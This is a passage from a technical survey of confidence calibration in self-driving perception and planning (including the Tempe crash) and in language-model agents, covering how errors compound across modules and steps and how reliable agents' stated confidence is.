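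Better calibrated position estimates do not always improve tracking. Küppers also recalibrated the variances from a detector that outputs one for each box. The best method raised tracking accuracy only from 36.8% to 37.7%, and the method that gave the best calibrated position intervals lowered it to 34.9%. Küppers attributes the drop to that method's narrower intervals. The tracker accepts a detection as the same object only if it lies within a region around the predicted position, so narrower intervals caused it to reject true matches and start new tracks. He suggests adjusting the filter's other noise settings when recalibrating the variances.

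### The Tempe crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Each time the software changed its label for her, it passed on the new label as if it were certain and dropped her tracking history. This is the opposite of the fault in most of the cases so far, in which software treated a confidence score as a probability.

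According to the *Vehicle Automation Report* by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the software used an object's label to assign it a goal. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, while it predicted that an object labelled "other" would stay where it was. The software also used the object's past positions to predict its path, but ignored them whenever the label changed.

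| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
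| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors kept detecting the woman as she walked across the road. A tracker that kept her past positions could have estimated her motion from them, however it classified her. But the software restarted its prediction each time it changed her label, and it never predicted that she would cross. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

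The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to stop within its braking limits. It could brake at no more than 7 m/s² and could increase its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Under those limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so it would have had to start braking about 2.1 seconds before impact.

The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it was concerned that false alarms would cause needless violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software still did not apply emergency braking, because it was designed to do so only when that could prevent the collision altogether. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

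Uber later changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version included other changes, so the simulation does not isolate the effect of keeping past positions.

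The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* names the human operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, not the software, as the probable cause. The operator was distracted by her phone. The report lists Uber's inadequate risk assessment and ineffective oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

Passing on a probability for each label would have avoided the abrupt changes. A planner that received "vehicle 40%, bicycle 35%, other 25%" could have considered a path for each, and a small change in the percentages would not have been a reason to discard the track. But calibrated percentages would not have been enough if no path allowed for someone walking across the road.

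### How likely is it that the road is empty?

A planner has to determine whether the space ahead is free, but a list of scored boxes does not contain that information. If no box covers a stretch of road, the list gives no probability that something is there, and recalibrating the scores can't supply one.

A segmentation network gives every pixel a probability of being road. Multiplying these values to find the probability that a region is all road can give too low a result, because errors in neighbouring pixels tend to occur together. For 1,000 pixels at 0.999 each, the product is only 37%, but the true probability could be far higher. Multiplying dependent scores therefore makes the planner too doubtful that the road is clear, although it made the maps too confident.

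Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, train a detector to answer the question directly. For each pixel, the network outputs an intensity, which is the expected number of object centres per unit of area. Adding up the intensity over a region gives the expected number of centres in it, Λ. If the centres follow a Poisson process, in which they occur independently of one another, then

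P(no centre in the region) = e^(−Λ).

If the expected number of objects in a region is 0.02, the region has a 98% chance of being free. The planner in the braking example would start to brake at about that probability if every object were a pedestrian.

The training loss gives a reason to trust these counts. For a region with uniform intensity that contains n centres, the loss is Λ − n × ln Λ, apart from a constant. Averaged over many similar regions, this is lowest when the predicted count Λ equals the average number of centres. Predicting too many objects raises the first term, and predicting too few raises the second.

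The researchers tested regions of 1,000 pixels, placed at random in street scenes from German cities. Their method had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0029, compared with 0.2245 for multiplying segmentation scores from the same network design. When they treated the location scores of two ordinary detectors in a similar way, the ECE was 0.9915, close to the maximum of 1. Even after recalibration, the segmentation scores gave errors at least ten times as large as the new method's.

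The contrast is less impressive than it looks, partly because the methods define a free region differently. Segmentation requires every pixel to be road, while the new method requires only that no object's centre lies inside. Nearly all small regions also meet the new method's definition. If an image of this size contained 20 objects scattered evenly, a random region would contain a centre only about 1% of the time, so always predicting a 99% chance of "free" would give an ECE near 0.

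A region can also be blocked without containing an object's centre, for example by the back of a lorry. Riedlinger and colleagues therefore extend the method to predict box sizes and compute the probability that no object's box overlaps the region. This probability is closer to what a planner needs, but it is harder to estimate. The ECE was 0.084 with the same network design, and 0.153 on images from drones. The detector was also less accurate, with an average precision of 49% to 55%, compared with 59% for Faster R-CNN. The researchers acknowledge that their model ignores the fact that real objects can't occupy the same space.

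The method is probably a sound way to define and train the right quantity, but its calibration still needs to improve. Its regions are also parts of a single image, so a planner would have to convert them into areas of the road and the times when the car will be there.

### Where an unseen object would matter

Even a good estimate of the probability that a spot is empty matters only if an object there would change what the car does. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) find such spots with a system that first runs a detector on a low-resolution image and computes the planner's action. The system then adds a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the ground and checks whether the action changes. The points where the action changes make up what they call the decision-sensitivity field.

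The main planner calculates the strongest deceleration that any object requires, then slows the car if it is at least 1 m/s² and brakes hard if it is at least 3.5 m/s². For a stationary object at distance d and a car travelling at speed v, the required deceleration is v²/2d. At 10 m/s on an otherwise clear road, missing a stationary object changes the planner's decision if the object is within 50 metres. If the car is already slowing for something else, missing the object changes the decision only within about 14 metres, where it would require hard braking.

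The system runs the detector at higher resolution on the parts of the image that show these places. It does the same for the detections that justify the current action, since one of them may be false. It repeats this until there is nothing new to check.

Pham and colleagues write that the field "measures action sensitivity, not object likelihood". A point directly in front of the car belongs to the field even if an object there is very unlikely. The field could therefore identify the regions that matter, and a point-process detector could estimate the chance that each is empty.

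On three driving datasets, the system chose the same action as a higher-resolution detector run on the whole image in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames, using about a quarter of the pixels. Choosing regions by the detector's uncertainty instead corrected fewer wrong actions than running the whole image at a moderately higher resolution. A detector may show no sign of uncertainty where it has missed an object entirely.

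They also prove that, under certain conditions, the action is exactly the one that running the detector on the whole image would produce. One condition is that the detector finds the same objects in a cropped image as in the whole one, which is only approximately true. Another is that objects that wouldn't change the action individually can't change it together. A planner that adds up expected losses can violate this, because two objects might each have a 1.5% chance of being a pedestrian and together exceed its 2% threshold. The proof therefore doesn't cover the kind of planner for which calibrated probabilities are most useful.

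The system can match the whole-image detector and still be unsafe. On one dataset, it found 41% of the objects that required braking but were missing from the low-resolution result, and on another it found 75%. The whole-image detector had also missed most of the objects that the system missed on the first dataset.

### Thresholds and collisions in simulation

Most of these results come from recorded data, where a wrong action doesn't affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the software drives a simulated car, so its mistakes affect the rest of the drive. Pham and colleagues ran 465 such drives with each version of their braking system. Preventable collisions occurred in two drives with planner-guided detection, five with the whole-image detector, and seven or eight with two lower resolutions. These numbers are too small to show an advantage over the whole-image detector. The evidence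 on needless hard braking is stronger, with 3.1 incidents per drive against 4.0.

That experiment changed where the detector looked, whereas *AutoAgent0* (2026) changed a score threshold directly. The score came from a module that checks proposed driving plans, not from an object detector. The system rejects a plan that scores below the threshold and switches to a recovery procedure. The researchers tested six thresholds on the same 34 simulated routes.

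At a threshold of 0.01, the car had six collisions and ran out of time on four routes. At the default of 0.43, it had two collisions and two timeouts. Thresholds of 0.60 and 0.84 reduced collisions, but the car ran out of time on 8 and 12 routes, respectively. A strict enough threshold can prevent collisions by stopping the car from making progress, so it would score well on a test that counted only collisions.

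The choice between nearby thresholds is much less certain. There were four collisions at 0.40, two at 0.43 and five at 0.45, a pattern that chance could easily produce on 34 routes. *AutoAgent0* does not claim that 0.43 is the best value elsewhere. The test also gives no reason to read 0.43 as a 43% chance that a plan is safe, because 34 routes with a handful of collisions are far too little data to measure calibration.

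## If every module is calibrated, is the whole system?

A system of calibrated modules is not necessarily calibrated. Calibration describes each module's scores separately, but the system's reliability also depends on whether the modules tend to fail together. Lin and colleagues prove this with a coin example. An agent has to complete two steps that each succeed half the time, so a score of 0.5 for each step is calibrated. Multiplying the scores gives a 1/4 chance that the agent completes the task, which is correct only if the two steps succeed or fail independently.

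Suppose one toss of a fair coin decides both steps. If both succeed on heads, the agent completes the task half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the agent never completes it. Each step's calibrated score is 1/2 in both cases, so multiplying the scores gives 1/4, which is wrong in both.

For two steps, the exact formula is

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

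where p₁ and p₂ are the steps' success rates and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. For the coin, this is 0.25 + 0.25ρ, which gives 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1. The product is right only when ρ is 0.

The success rates limit how far off the product can be. Two steps can't both succeed more often than the less reliable one does, or less often than p₁ + p₂ − 1. If each succeeds 90% of the time, both succeed in 80% to 90% of runs, so the product of 81% is at most 9 percentage points off. The range is much wider for long tasks. For 20 steps that each succeed 95% of the time, the product is 36%, but the true rate could be anything from 0 to 95%.

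If the average number of failed steps stays the same, positively correlated errors make long tasks more reliable than the product implies, because the failures are concentrated in fewer runs and more runs have none. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) correctly says that this correlation increases the variance in the number of failed steps, but wrongly concludes that it makes long tasks less reliable. When two steps both succeed only if the same coin lands heads, the chance of success is 50%, but the paper's formula gives at most 29%.

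### Which success rates can be multiplied?

Multiplication is correct if each step's success rate covers only the runs in which every earlier step succeeded. This is the chain rule of probability:

P(all succeed) = P(step 1 succeeds) × P(step 2 succeeds, given that step 1 did) × P(step 3 succeeds, given that steps 1 and 2 did) × …

The rule holds however strongly the steps depend on each other. If both steps succeed on heads, the second always succeeds when the first does, so the product is 1/2 × 1. If they succeed on opposite sides, the second never succeeds when the first does, so the product is 1/2 × 0.

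Suppose an agent books a flight and then a hotel, and sometimes misreads the dates of the trip. Here are 100 invented runs.

| | Hotel right | Hotel wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Flight wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Each booking is right in 80% of all runs, and both are right in 76%. Multiplying the two overall (marginal) rates gives 64%, which is too low because misread dates usually make both bookings wrong. Among the 80 runs with the right flight, the hotel is right in 95%, and 0.80 × 0.95 gives the correct 76%.

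Calibrated step scores have the same limitation as overall rates. A calibrated hotel score of 0.8 averages over all bookings with that score, including those made after a wrong flight. To get the 95%, a developer would also have to label the flights and count only the runs where the flight was right. Runs with no earlier errors become scarce in long tasks. If each step succeeded 95% of the time when all earlier steps were right, only about 377 of 1,000 runs would reach step 20 without an error.

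### Averages of calibrated scores

Averaging calibrated scores can also produce a miscalibrated one. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) gives an example with two scores that are each either 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The event never happens when both scores are 0.25, happens half the time when they differ, and always happens when both are 0.75. Each score is calibrated. When the first is 0.25, for example, the second is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.75, so the event happens 25% of the time, the average of 0% and 50%. But the average of the two scores is miscalibrated, because it is 0.25 only when both scores are 0.25, and then the event never happens.

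Like the averaged map scores described earlier, this average is not extreme enough when separate pieces of evidence agree. Recalibrating the average would fix this example by mapping 0.25 to 0 and 0.75 to 1, but recalibrating the two separate scores would change nothing because they are already calibrated.

Even the best possible combination of calibrated inputs can be miscalibrated for some groups of cases. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) simulated a person and a model, each making predictions calibrated on the information they had. A downstream model then output the observed frequency of the outcome for every combination of their predictions. When the researchers grouped cases by the person's information, the downstream model's ECE was 0.090 in one setting and 0.144 in another, probably because the person's prediction conveyed only part of what the person knew.

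### Predicting where an obstacle will be

Modules that output measurements with error margins have the same problem. *Marginal Calibration Does Not Compose* (Baral, 2026) simulates a robot that predicts where a moving obstacle will be in three seconds. One module estimates the obstacle's position and another estimates its velocity. The robot multiplies the velocity by three seconds and adds the result to the position.

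Both modules state their uncertainty correctly. The position errors have a standard deviation σ_p of 0.30 metres, and the velocity errors have a standard deviation σ_v of 0.20 metres per second. For a prediction H seconds ahead, the variance of the error is

σ_p² + H²σ_v² + 2Hρσ_pσ_v,

where ρ is the correlation between the two modules' errors. With these values and H = 3, the variance is 0.45 + 0.36ρ.

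A positive correlation means that when the position estimate is too far forward, the velocity estimate tends to be too high, so the errors add up. This could easily happen if software calculates velocity from the change in position between two frames, because an error in the latest position affects both estimates. With a negative correlation, the errors partly cancel.

A planner that receives only the two uncertainties might treat the errors as independent and drop the last term. Its nominal 95% interval then extends 1.31 metres on either side of the prediction, whatever the actual correlation. If the correlation is +0.9, the interval should extend 1.72 metres, and the planner's interval contains the obstacle only 86.5% of the time. If the correlation is −0.9, the interval needs to extend only 0.70 metres, and the planner's interval contains the obstacle 99.98% of the time.

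Baral proves that no rule that uses only the separate uncertainties can avoid this problem. The two uncertainties are the same at both correlations, so any such rule must give the same answer in both cases. The right answers differ, so the rule is wrong in at least one case. The proof does not assume normally distributed errors.

Baral then tested how this affects a robot's behaviour. The robot crosses a six-metre stretch at one metre per second while an obstacle moves across its path. Every 0.2 seconds, the robot estimates the collision risk and moves only if it is below 5%. Each row of the table covers 30,000 simulated crossings. The "worst case" planner assumes the errors always add up fully, which gives a standard deviation of σ_p + Hσ_v, or 0.90 metres.

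| Correlation | Planner's assumption | Collisions per 10,000 | Average steps spent stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.9 | Independent errors | 39.7 | 12.40 |
| +0.9 | True correlation | 8.7 | 14.92 |
| +0.9 | Worst case | 7.3 | 15.16 |
| 0 | Independent errors (true here) | 25.7 | 12.02 |
| −0.9 | Independent errors | 1.7 | 10.89 |
| −0.9 | True correlation | 164.0 | 6.74 |
| −0.9 | Worst case | 0.0 | 14.33 |

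At a correlation of +0.9, wrongly assuming independence made collisions 4.6 times as common. The planner underestimated how far the obstacle might be from its predicted position, so it moved when it should have waited.

### Why the better calibrated planner crashed more

At a correlation of −0.9, calibration made the robot less safe. The planner that used the true correlation had 164 collisions per 10,000 crossings, while the miscalibrated one had 1.7. The miscalibrated planner greatly underestimated the accuracy of its predictions, so it often calculated a risk above 5% and stopped. In many of these cases, the calibrated planner correctly calculated a risk below 5% and moved.

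The fault is in the 5% limit. By the cost formula given earlier, a 5% threshold is right only if a collision is 19 times as bad as a needless 0.2-second stop. The calibrated planner spent 4.15 fewer steps (0.83 seconds) stopped per crossing but had about 162 more collisions per 10,000 crossings. It saved about 51 seconds for each extra collision, which is too little to justify a collision for almost any robot.

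Accurate risk estimates show when a limit is too lax, but someone still has to lower it. In a separate set of trials at +0.9, lowering the limit from 5% to 1% reduced the calibrated planner's collisions from 11.7 to 1.7 per 10,000. At −0.9, the same change increased its average time stopped from 6.65 steps to 8.52, still less than the miscalibrated planner's 10.81 steps at the 5% limit.

Keeping the miscalibration as a hidden safety margin is also unsafe. The same assumption made the robot too cautious at −0.9 and too bold at +0.9, and the modules' separate uncertainties are not enough to tell which case applies.

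Measuring the correlation took little data in the simulation. With 250 joint samples of the two errors, the 95% intervals had true coverage between 93% and 97% in over 92% of repeated trials. But the simulation included only two modules, with normally distributed errors and a fixed correlation. Baral presents it as a demonstration of the mechanism, not as evidence of how often real robots fail this way. Software that estimates position and velocity together, as many Kalman filters do, already tracks the correlation. The problem arises when separate modules report only their own uncertainties.

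### When one module receives another's mistakes

Connecting modules can also make a calibrated module miscalibrated by changing its inputs. Developers often train and calibrate a downstream module on true inputs, but in use it receives an upstream module's predictions. This shifts its input distribution even if the outside world stays the same.

In *Confidence Calibration for Systems with Cascaded Predictive Modules* (2023), Gong, Yao and colleagues tested this on indoor scenes from Matterport3D, a collection of images with measured depths. An upstream network estimated the distance to each point in an image. A downstream network used the depth maps of two images to predict how much their views overlapped. The researchers trained the downstream network on true depth maps and calibrated its prediction intervals with two existing methods, without data from the whole system. They also tested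 a simulated system with random noise added to the upstream outputs. The table shows how often nominal 90% intervals contained the true value.

| How the intervals were calibrated | Simulated system | Indoor scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Downstream module only, weighted for the shift in inputs | 74.6% | 27.5% |
| Downstream module only, adaptive method | 71.1% | 19.6% |
| Whole system, from first input to final output | 89.8% | 90.9% |

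The weighted method gives more influence to calibration examples that resemble the inputs the module will receive. It failed because those inputs can be wrong as well as unusual. Suppose the depth network places a wall at five metres when it is at three. The downstream network could give the right overlap for a wall at five metres and still be wrong about the room. Its calibration data can't reveal this error, because the depths in that data are always correct.

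Calibrating the whole system made the intervals reflect its real uncertainty, but they were then too wide to be of much use. For the indoor scenes, their average width was 1.14, which is wider than the full range of an overlap ratio, 0 to 1. The weighted method's intervals, with an average width of 0.33, had made the system look far more precise than it was.

Data linking the first input to the final output can be expensive or impossible to collect, so Gong and colleagues also derive a limit on the system's error from separate tests of each module. The limit is the sum of how much the upstream error changes the downstream output and how wrong the downstream module is on true inputs. For a 90% interval, their method divides the permitted 10% of failures between these two parts to give the narrowest interval. Like the worst-case planner, the method is cautious because it does not assume that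 the parts are independent, and its intervals for the indoor scenes contained the true value 99.6% of the time. A refined version, which calibrates groups of similar examples separately, reduced that figure to 90.8%, with intervals only slightly wider than those from whole-system calibration.

### How dependent are an agent's steps?

Language model agents are likely to make related mistakes because each step builds on earlier ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed multi-agent runs. The original fault typically appeared 18% of the way through a run, long before the failure became visible. In 72% of the runs, an observation or message contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. Steps can also fail together because a hard task makes every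 step more likely to go wrong.

Lin and colleagues measured the dependence on ALFWorld, a benchmark of simulated household tasks. An agent built on the Qwen3.5-9B model played 512 episodes of up to 50 steps. The benchmark's planner can compute the remaining steps to the goal, and the researchers counted a step as correct if it did not lengthen this plan.

| Number of steps | Product of the steps' success rates | Actual chance that all were correct |
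|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.490 | 0.622 |
| 50 | 0.139 | 0.274 |

The product was too low both times, as the formula predicts for positively correlated steps. A small difference per step can cause this. Over 20 steps, a product of 0.490 corresponds to a success rate of 96.5% per step, and 0.622 to 97.7%.

The agent played each game about four times, so the researchers could separate the effect of errors causing later errors from the effect of some games being harder. They measured the correlation between the success of a step and the success of all the steps before it. The correlation was 0.079 across all games but only 0.035 among repeated attempts at the same game, so differences in difficulty seem to account for much of the dependence. Error propagation and differences in difficulty both make the product too low, but a developer would have to address them differently.

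In a companion experiment, Lin and colleagues removed most of the reasons for dependence. They gave a model chains of four unrelated questions and counted a chain as successful if all four answers were right. When the model answered each mathematics question in a separate context, the product of its success rates on the individual questions was 0.392, and the actual success rate for chains was 0.380. When all four questions shared a context, the figures were 0.372 and 0.420, with a correlation of 0.089 between errors. None of the other three conditions had a detectable correlation, and this one was barely detectable, so the result is weak evidence that sharing a context matters.

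The shared mathematics chains also show that dependence between steps doesn't explain every inaccurate product of confidences. Multiplying the model's stated confidences gave 0.840, twice the actual success rate of 0.420. The model's overconfidence on individual questions raised the estimate by 0.468, while ignoring the positive correlation lowered it by 0.048. Positive correlation makes the true success rate higher than the product of the steps' success rates, so it can't be the reason a product of confidences is far too high.

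*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026), a larger test of 19 models, found a wider gap. Agents attempted chains of up to 20 subtasks by calling web services. The researchers also tested each subtask separately and multiplied the success rates. For chains of two, the product almost exactly matched the actual success rate (84.4% against 84.3%). For chains of 20, the product was 41.4%, but the actual success rate was 74.4%.

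Part of this gap comes from the grading, which checks only the final subtask of a chain and the earlier results that later ones depend on. An agent can therefore pass despite an error in another step. Most failures also came from a few specific places, whereas multiplying average success rates treats failure as a small risk at every step. In 169 of the 219 failed runs on 20-subtask chains, the agent did the required work but gave a wrong or incomplete final answer, and 167 of these runs came from two of the nine simulated settings.

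### What counts as a successful step?

The measured dependence between steps varies with how success is defined. Lin and colleagues applied three definitions to the same ALFWorld runs and to the runs of a second agent, built on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the correlation between a step's success and the success of all earlier steps, among repeated attempts at the same game.

| A step succeeds if it | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
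|---|---|---|
| Does not move the agent farther from the goal | 0.035 | 0.021 |
| Is an action that the environment allows | 0.178 | 0.267 |
| Moves the agent closer to the goal | 0.395 | 0.265 |

The first definition is so lenient that Llama's steps met it 96% of the time. That leaves little variation to measure, and Llama's correlation of 0.021 could be due to chance. A claim that an agent's steps are nearly independent is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

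Lin and colleagues also raise a more basic objection to their own proof. In the coin example, a step succeeds if it meets its own local goal. One could instead count a step as successful only if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. When the two steps succeed on opposite sides of the coin, the task is impossible from the start, so neither step ever succeeds under the new definition. The calibrated score for each step would then be 0 instead of 0.5, and the product would correctly be 0 as well.

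The new definition removes only half of the problem, though they conclude that it removes all of it. If both steps succeed only when the same coin shows heads, the agent can still complete the task after step 1 on heads but not on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so scores of 0.5 are calibrated, but their product is 1/4 when the true probability of completing the task is 1/2. Under this definition, a task that has become impossible counts as a failure at every later step, so multiplying the steps' overall success rates counts the same failure repeatedly. Multiplying each step's success rate given that the earlier steps succeeded still gives the correct probability.

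The definition makes multiplication unnecessary, because the last step succeeds exactly when the task does. But nobody can observe during a run whether the task can still succeed. Estimating the probability that it can would be as hard as estimating the whole task's reliability, which is what the step scores were supposed to provide.

Local definitions have a different weakness. Because an agent can sometimes recover from a wrong step, the chance that every step is correct is lower than the chance that the task succeeds. On ALFWorld, recovery rarely led to success. After Qwen's first error, the remaining plan returned to its earlier length in 60% of episodes, but the agent completed the task in only 10%, mostly because it had used too many of its 50 steps undoing the error's effects.

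## Can an agent's stated confidence be used to decide what it does?

A language model agent makes many choices that depend on how likely it is to be right. It can answer a question or abstain, rely on what it knows or call a tool, continue alone or hand over to a larger model, and accept another agent's claim or check it. Developers often use a confidence score to make these choices. Such scores sometimes rank an agent's answers usefully, but few are accurate enough to treat as probabilities, and agents often fail to act on them anyway.

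### Three numbers called confidence

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) divides the usual confidence scores into token probabilities, agreement between sampled answers, and stated confidence. All three are numbers between 0 and 1, but they describe different events.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that the model would write exactly that text, which *UMAS* (2026) describes as a proxy for confidence that takes little compute. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia writes "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It is Canberra" 30% of the time and "Sydney" 20% of the time. The output "Canberra" has a probability of 50%, although the model gives that answer in 80% of runs.

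A developer can estimate a confidence figure such as 80% by running the model several times and counting how often the answers match. This measures the chance that another run would produce the same answer, so a model that has learned a common misconception can give the same wrong answer every time. The method is also awkward for agents because, as Lin and colleagues point out, repeating a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment instead of measuring the same event again.

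Only stated confidence is presented as an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. The prompt determines whether that estimate is about the next action, the final answer or the success of the whole task. But the model generates the number as text, and nothing in that process makes it match how often the model is right.

If the answer is a single token, such as "Safe" or "Unsafe", its probability avoids the problem of wording, but it may still be useless if the model reasons first. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, found that Qwen3 models gave nearly all their final tokens a probability close to 1. Their explanation, which also fits the reasoning guard described earlier, is that the last token merely copies a decision the model has already made. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct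 answers left these probabilities close to 1. Supervised fine-tuning, which taught the models to answer directly, calibrated them much better. For the largest model on a content moderation dataset, the ECE was 17.3% before training, 10.7% after reinforcement learning and 3.9% after fine-tuning. Accuracy on that dataset was almost the same, at 88.8% after reinforcement learning and 88.1% after fine-tuning, though reinforcement learning did about 2.5 points better on commonsense questions.

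### Handing over and calling tools

*Adaptive Vision-Language Model Routing for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a small model operates a computer from screenshots and hands difficult actions to a larger one. It computes the small model's confidence as

confidence = (mean log-probability of the tokens + 3) / 3,

and hands over if this is below 0.80 for easy actions or 0.92 for hard ones. A confidence of 0.80 corresponds to a mean log-probability of −0.6, or a typical token probability of e^(−0.6), about 0.55. If the action is 20 tokens long, the chance that the model would write exactly those tokens is e^(−12), or about 6 in a million. The 0.80 is therefore neither the chance that the action is right nor the chance that the model would choose it again. The score may still rank actions well enough for a tuned threshold to work.

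*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) compares a method that reads the model's internal activations with three baseline scores for deciding when to call a tool. For the first, the model states its confidence c, from 0 to 100, that it can answer without tools, and its need for tools is scored as 1 − c/100. The second is the probability that the model's first token starts a tool call, which measures how likely the model is to call a tool, not how likely it is to need one. For the third, the model is asked whether it can manage without tools, and the score is the probability of "No". The paper sets cut-offs for these baselines at fixed quantiles, so it uses only the order of the scores. Several cut-offs for stated confidence gave identical results because so many of the scores were tied.

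Even a calibrated score of this kind would not be enough to decide whether to call a tool. A call is worthwhile if

(chance of being right with the tool − chance without it) × value of a right answer > cost of the call.

An agent's confidence in a direct answer estimates only its chance of being right without a tool. In *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a small model solved 63.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, without tools. It solved only 48.6% when prompted to use a code interpreter, but 77.0% after reinforcement learning in using the interpreter. Low confidence in a direct answer would therefore have been a poor reason to call the interpreter before that training and a good one afterwards.

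### Search makes wrong answers more confident

That study mainly examined how tools change stated confidence. It compared Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, without tools, with a prompt to use a tool, and after reinforcement learning in using the tool. The table gives the average confidence on questions that all three versions answered wrongly. NQ and HotpotQA are sets of factual questions, and AIME is a mathematics competition.

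| Questions | Tool | No tool | Prompted to use it | Trained to use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | Web search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Web search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code interpreter | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code interpreter | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, but a search nearly always returns passages, relevant or not, and these often share words with the question. The agent seems to treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right.

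This is plausible, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the tool from that of the question type, because it tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics. Even with the code interpreter, the model was far from calibrated, with an average confidence of 0.87 on wrong answers.

No one seems to have repeated the comparison between tools on a large model. The closest evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who had two models answer the same 300 HotpotQA questions by searching a set of documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right more often than the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 (71.7% against 65.7%), but its forecasts of its own success had twice the calibration error (0.248 against 0.125). So a more capable model can still be an overconfident search agent. But Gemini wasn't also tested without the search tool, so these results don't show that searching made it overconfident.

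### Rewarding honest confidence

One remedy is to reward an agent for accurate confidence as well as correct answers, but a simple version lets the agent avoid any penalty by giving bad answers and stating zero confidence in them. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the stated confidence q. A correct answer then earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one earns −q², so both earn 0 when q is 0.

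Xuan and colleagues propose a reward that keeps the two apart:

- correct answer: 1 + β₁ × (1 − (1 − q)²)
- wrong answer: −β₂ × q²

Here β₁ and β₂ are positive constants. A correct answer now earns at least 1, and a wrong one never earns more than 0.

Suppose an agent has a chance p of being right and both constants, β₁ and β₂, are 1. Under either reward, it does best by stating q = p, which gives an expected reward of p² under the simple version and p + p² under the new one. Improving from no chance of success to a 10% chance adds only 0.01 under the simple reward but 0.11 under the new one, so the new reward gives an agent facing hard questions much more reason to improve. Stating q = p is best only if the constants are equal. If β₁ were twice β₂, an agent with a 50% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by stating 67%.

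The results fit this analysis. On NQ, the simple reward lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.528 to 0.091, but its accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.3%. The new reward lowered ECE less, to 0.303, but raised accuracy to 45.5%. On SimpleQA-verified, a set of factual questions not used in training, the new reward lowered the ECEs of three models of 3 to 7 billion parameters from 0.610 to 0.192, from 0.441 to 0.150 and from 0.287 to 0.106, with little change in accuracy. It helped less with the hard mathematics of AIME 2024, where the ECE of an agent with a code interpreter fell only from 0.692 to 0.573.

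### Forecasting success during a task

An agent on a long task needs to predict failure early enough to change course. Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step for the probability that they would eventually succeed, and compared each forecast with the final outcome. They used the HotpotQA questions, with a limit of six steps, and the ALFWorld household tasks described earlier, with a limit of 50. Their baseline was a model fitted to predict success from the step number alone.

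| Agent and task | ECE, stated forecast | ECE, step number | AUROC, stated forecast | AUROC, step number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 0.125 | 0.046 | 0.591 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 0.209 | 0.021 | 0.533 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | 0.650 | 0.009 | 0.293 | 0.768 |

The ECE columns favour the baseline, because the researchers fitted it to real outcomes but did not adjust the agents' forecasts. The AUROC columns are a fairer test of whether the forecasts contain useful information. On HotpotQA, Qwen's forecasts ranked its runs slightly better than the step number did, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Gemini's forecasts ranked its runs clearly better than the step number did, but those runs were so short and similar in length that the step number was no better than chance.

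On ALFWorld, the step number predicted a run's outcome much better than the agent's forecast did. Successful runs finish early, while failing ones tend to continue until the limit, so a run that has reached step 40 is more likely to fail. Llama's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.293, well below the 0.5 of random guessing, so its higher forecasts tended to come from runs that failed. A controller that let the agent continue whenever its forecast was high would have done better by ignoring the forecast.

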